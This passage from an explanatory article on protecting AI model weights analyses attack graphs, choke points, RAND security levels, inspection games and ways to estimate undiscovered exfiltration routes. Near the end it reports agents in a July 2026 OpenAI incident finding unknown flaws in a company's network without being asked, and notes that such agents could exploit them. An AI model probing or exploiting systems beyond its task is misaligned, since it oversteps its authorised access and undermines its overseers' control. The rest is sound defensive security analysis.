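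The SL5 draft takes the idea much further. It puts every system that holds weights inside a Weight Enclave, and on an attack graph each enclave has only two exits, the capped link and the encrypted physical media.

An analyst who looks for choke points in an existing network needs a nearly complete list of routes. A company that redesigns its network around a choke point needs to confirm that nothing bypasses it, such as a second copy of the weights or an extra cable, and it can search its own buildings and servers for those. At SL4, RAND wants the exposed part of the system to be small enough for people to review all the security-critical code and hardware, often by hand. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". On this view, reducing the number of places an attacker can reach matters more than finding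 the flaws in them.

Redesign does little to protect research know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing into compartments so that few people hold all of it. Keeping fewer copies of the weights also means having fewer backups, and a choke point is an obvious target that opens every route through it if it fails.

### What the redesign costs researchers

Much of the burden would fall on researchers as lost time. RAND notes that many of their current tools give full access to the weights and so fit none of its approved interfaces. These include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. At SL4, popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they depend on so many outside packages, and securing or replacing them would take a very large effort. RAND also suggests that changes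 to the code that handles access to the weights should wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have time to spot a malicious change.

The SL5 draft requires more, including a ban on interactive coding that would slow every experiment that involves the weights. Researchers could reach the protected network only from "Red Zones", shielded and normally windowless rooms where the draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls. Anyone without the highest of the five clearances would need a constant escort. Training data and other material from outside would stay in a separate area until it passed screening for hidden attacks.

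Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much these controls would slow research. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A slow system can also weaken security, because researchers who find the enclave unbearable have a reason to keep an unofficial copy of the weights elsewhere. The redesign would then have created a route to the weights that is missing from the graph.

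A company can prepare the strict design now and put off the burden of using it. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. IFP, an American think tank, recommends the same approach for the United States and argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, gives small examples. A company could lay the extra network cables now and leave them unused, or, to find out what isolation would break, record which websites employees need.

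Preparation still costs money, and it protects nothing until the company makes the switch. Some of it also has to start very early, because security features in AI chips take years to develop and a chip company can't add them after finishing the design.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

A minimum cut doesn't require any prediction of what the attacker will do, because it closes every drawn path. Once some paths stay open, the attacker's choice matters. In a network interdiction model, the defender first spends a budget $b$ on blocking steps. The attacker then sees the result and takes the best remaining route. If $q(e)$ is the chance that the attacker succeeds at step $e$, the defender looks for

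$$\min_{D \subseteq E,\; c(D) \le b} \;\; \max_{P \cap D = \varnothing} \;\; \prod_{e \in P} q(e),$$

where $D$ is the set of blocked steps and $P$ is an attack path that avoids them. A minimum cut gives the smallest budget that brings this value down to zero.

If each step in the ten-point example succeeds half the time, the attacker's best route is the four-step one through the build pipeline, which succeeds 6.3% of the time. Each of the other routes has five steps and succeeds 3.1% of the time.

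| Budget | Best purchase | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | None that helps | 6.3% |
| 3–6 | B→R | 3.1% |
| 7 or more | G→t and M→t | 0% |

Raising the budget from 3 to 6 doesn't help, because the attacker switches to another route of equal length. Spending all 6 on I→W would close four of the seven paths without reducing the attacker's chance of success. But the attacker in this model is assumed to know the network and the defences perfectly. Closing four paths might help against a less informed attacker.

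Choosing controls is a Stackelberg game because the defender moves first and the attacker responds. In *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks*, Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2023) study such a game with some of the roles reversed. Their attacker removes links from a network to force traffic onto a chosen route, and their defender publishes slightly false distances to make this harder. The defender knows neither the attacker's chosen route nor their budget, so the model assigns probabilities to both. It also includes the harm to honest users who rely on the false distances. Miller and colleagues prove that one version of the problem is NP-hard, but their approximate methods often found an optimal solution.

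A company could describe its uncertainty about attackers' goals and budgets in the same way. This would not cover a route missing from the graph, because the analyst can assign probabilities only to possibilities someone has identified.

### Spot checks and the smallest cut

A company can use a cut for inspection as well as blocking. It may have a few specialists who can inspect one system at a time for signs of an intruder. The mathematician Stefan Rass and colleagues devised a game called Cut-The-Rope for this situation. The attacker advances along a path unseen, and the defender inspects systems at random. If the attacker has already passed through an inspected system, they lose the progress they made beyond it.

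A simplified version shows why cuts matter in such games. Suppose the company can inspect one system during an attack and catches the attacker if that system lies on the attacker's path. Let $k$ be the smallest number of systems that together cover every path. The company's best strategy is to pick one of those $k$ systems at random, each with probability $1/k$. The proof has two halves:

1. Every path contains at least one of the $k$ systems, so the company catches the attacker with a probability of at least $1/k$, whichever path the attacker takes.
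2. By Menger's theorem, $k$ paths exist that share no intermediate system. An attacker who picks one of these at random faces a chance of at most $1/k$, whichever system the company inspects.

Neither side can improve on $1/k$, so guarding a smallest cut is optimal. In the ten-point example, $k$ is two, so the company can catch at least 50% of attacks by inspecting the identity system half the time and the build pipeline the other half.

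An unmodelled path breaks the first half of the proof because it may contain none of the guarded systems. Suppose an engineer keeps an unofficial copy of the weights on the laptop, so that L→t exists. An attacker who knows this avoids the identity system and the build pipeline, and the company's chance of catching them falls from 50% to zero. The second half still holds because the attacker can always ignore the extra path, so arrows missing from the graph can only help the attacker in this game.

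The company can hedge by inspecting the laptop, the identity system and the build pipeline a third of the time each. It catches the attacker at least a third of the time, whether or not L→t exists. This beats the original strategy if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the arrow exists and the attacker knows about it. Real inspections can miss an intruder. If they find one only 80% of the time, the chance of catching the attacker falls by a fifth under both strategies.

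### Planning for uncertain arrows

The analyst can hedge in the same way when choosing what to block, by using a robust version of the minimum cut. This adds arrows that might exist and requires the plan to work even if they do. Suppose the analyst suspects that the weight store has an outside backup (W→t) and that the inference server has a maintenance link to its manufacturer (R→t). Ruling out the backup would cost 2, and ruling out the link would cost 3.

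Blocking the two exits is no longer enough, and blocking the two suspected arrows as well brings the cost to 12. Blocking L→I, A→I and B→R still costs 10 and works whether or not the suspected arrows exist, because it keeps the attacker from reaching the starting point of either one. This is therefore the robust plan, although it cost 3 more than the best cut when the analyst assumed the graph was complete.

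Adding every conceivable arrow would make any plan unaffordable, so robust models often limit how many uncertain arrows can exist at once. If the company prepares for only one uncertain arrow at a time, it can ignore the 13 pairs of arrows that get past two cuts in sequence. That is reasonable when missing arrows are rare and unrelated, but much less so if one careless team set up both the hidden entrance and the forgotten backup.

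Even a robust plan covers only the arrows that somebody suspected might exist. It works best for known habits, such as making undocumented backups, and offers no special protection against a kind of flaw that nobody has imagined.

### Looking for the missing arrows

Testers can use the condition for a missing arrow to decide where to look. They should start from the points that an attacker can still reach with the company's blocks in place and try to get to any point that still leads to the goal. Testers who must first break in from the internet may spend their whole budget on one entrance and never test the rest.

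RAND's proposed rules for red teams at SL3 avoid this problem. The company gives employee logins, the system's design and its code to an elite outside team, which can also ask for any other access that would let it test a different part of the system. At SL4, a second group starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for ways out. In the ten-point example, this group would search for arrows such as W→t and R→t.

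RAND also wants SL4 companies to automate some of this work. A harmless program inside the protected area constantly tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. If it succeeds, the isolation has a gap. Some specialists call this blue-dye testing. Unlike a red team, the program runs continuously, so if an engineer opens a connection by mistake, the test might detect it the same day. But it finds only the kinds of exit its designers programmed it to try.

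AI agents can search more flexibly. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a thesis that Rass co-supervised, argues that owners should attack their own robots before criminals do. It proposes combining machine learning with game theory so that software can find and exploit weaknesses by itself. Mayoral-Vilches wanted to build an AI that hacks robots better than any human, and he considers this goal largely achieved. He studied robots rather than data centres, but the agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident found previously unknown flaws in a company's own network without anyone asking them to.

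That incident also shows that an agent good enough to find missing arrows can use them, so the company has to include the test environment in its attack graph. Agents would also need to test more than software. They could find a forgotten network connection, but probably not an administrator who would take a bribe.

### Estimating how many routes remain

When a red team reports 20 routes, the company can fix them, but it doesn't know whether 2 or 200 remain. It can make a rough estimate with a method biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Similarly, the company can have two teams look for routes independently, then check how many of the second team's routes the first team also found.

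Suppose the first team finds 20 routes around the company's cut, the second finds 15, and 10 routes appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, its 15 must be half of the total, so about 30 exist. In general,

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of routes that the teams found and $m$ is the number they have in common. The teams found 25 different routes between them, so about five remain.

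That figure is probably too low. The calculation assumes that every route is equally easy to find, whereas real teams tend to find the same obvious ones. This inflates the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. The table shows a company with 75 routes, of which 60 are hard to find:

| | Easy routes | Hard routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing routes | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Found by the first team | 12 | 8 | 20 |
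| Found by the second team | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Average overlap | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |

The two teams' totals and their overlap are unchanged, so the formula again gives 30. But 50 routes remain undiscovered instead of five, and nearly all are the kind a patient, well-funded attacker is better placed to find.

Teams that share training, tools or assumptions make the problem worse. Two runs of the same AI model are an extreme case, because the second run will probably miss any weakness that the first can't recognise. A company that wants a useful estimate should compare lists from teams with different backgrounds, or from an AI agent and a human team.

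The estimate can also be too high. If one team searches the network and the other searches the buildings, they will have few routes in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. Both teams therefore need to search the same areas. With such small numbers, chance also affects the estimate: an overlap of 8 would have given about 38, and an overlap of 12 would have given 25.
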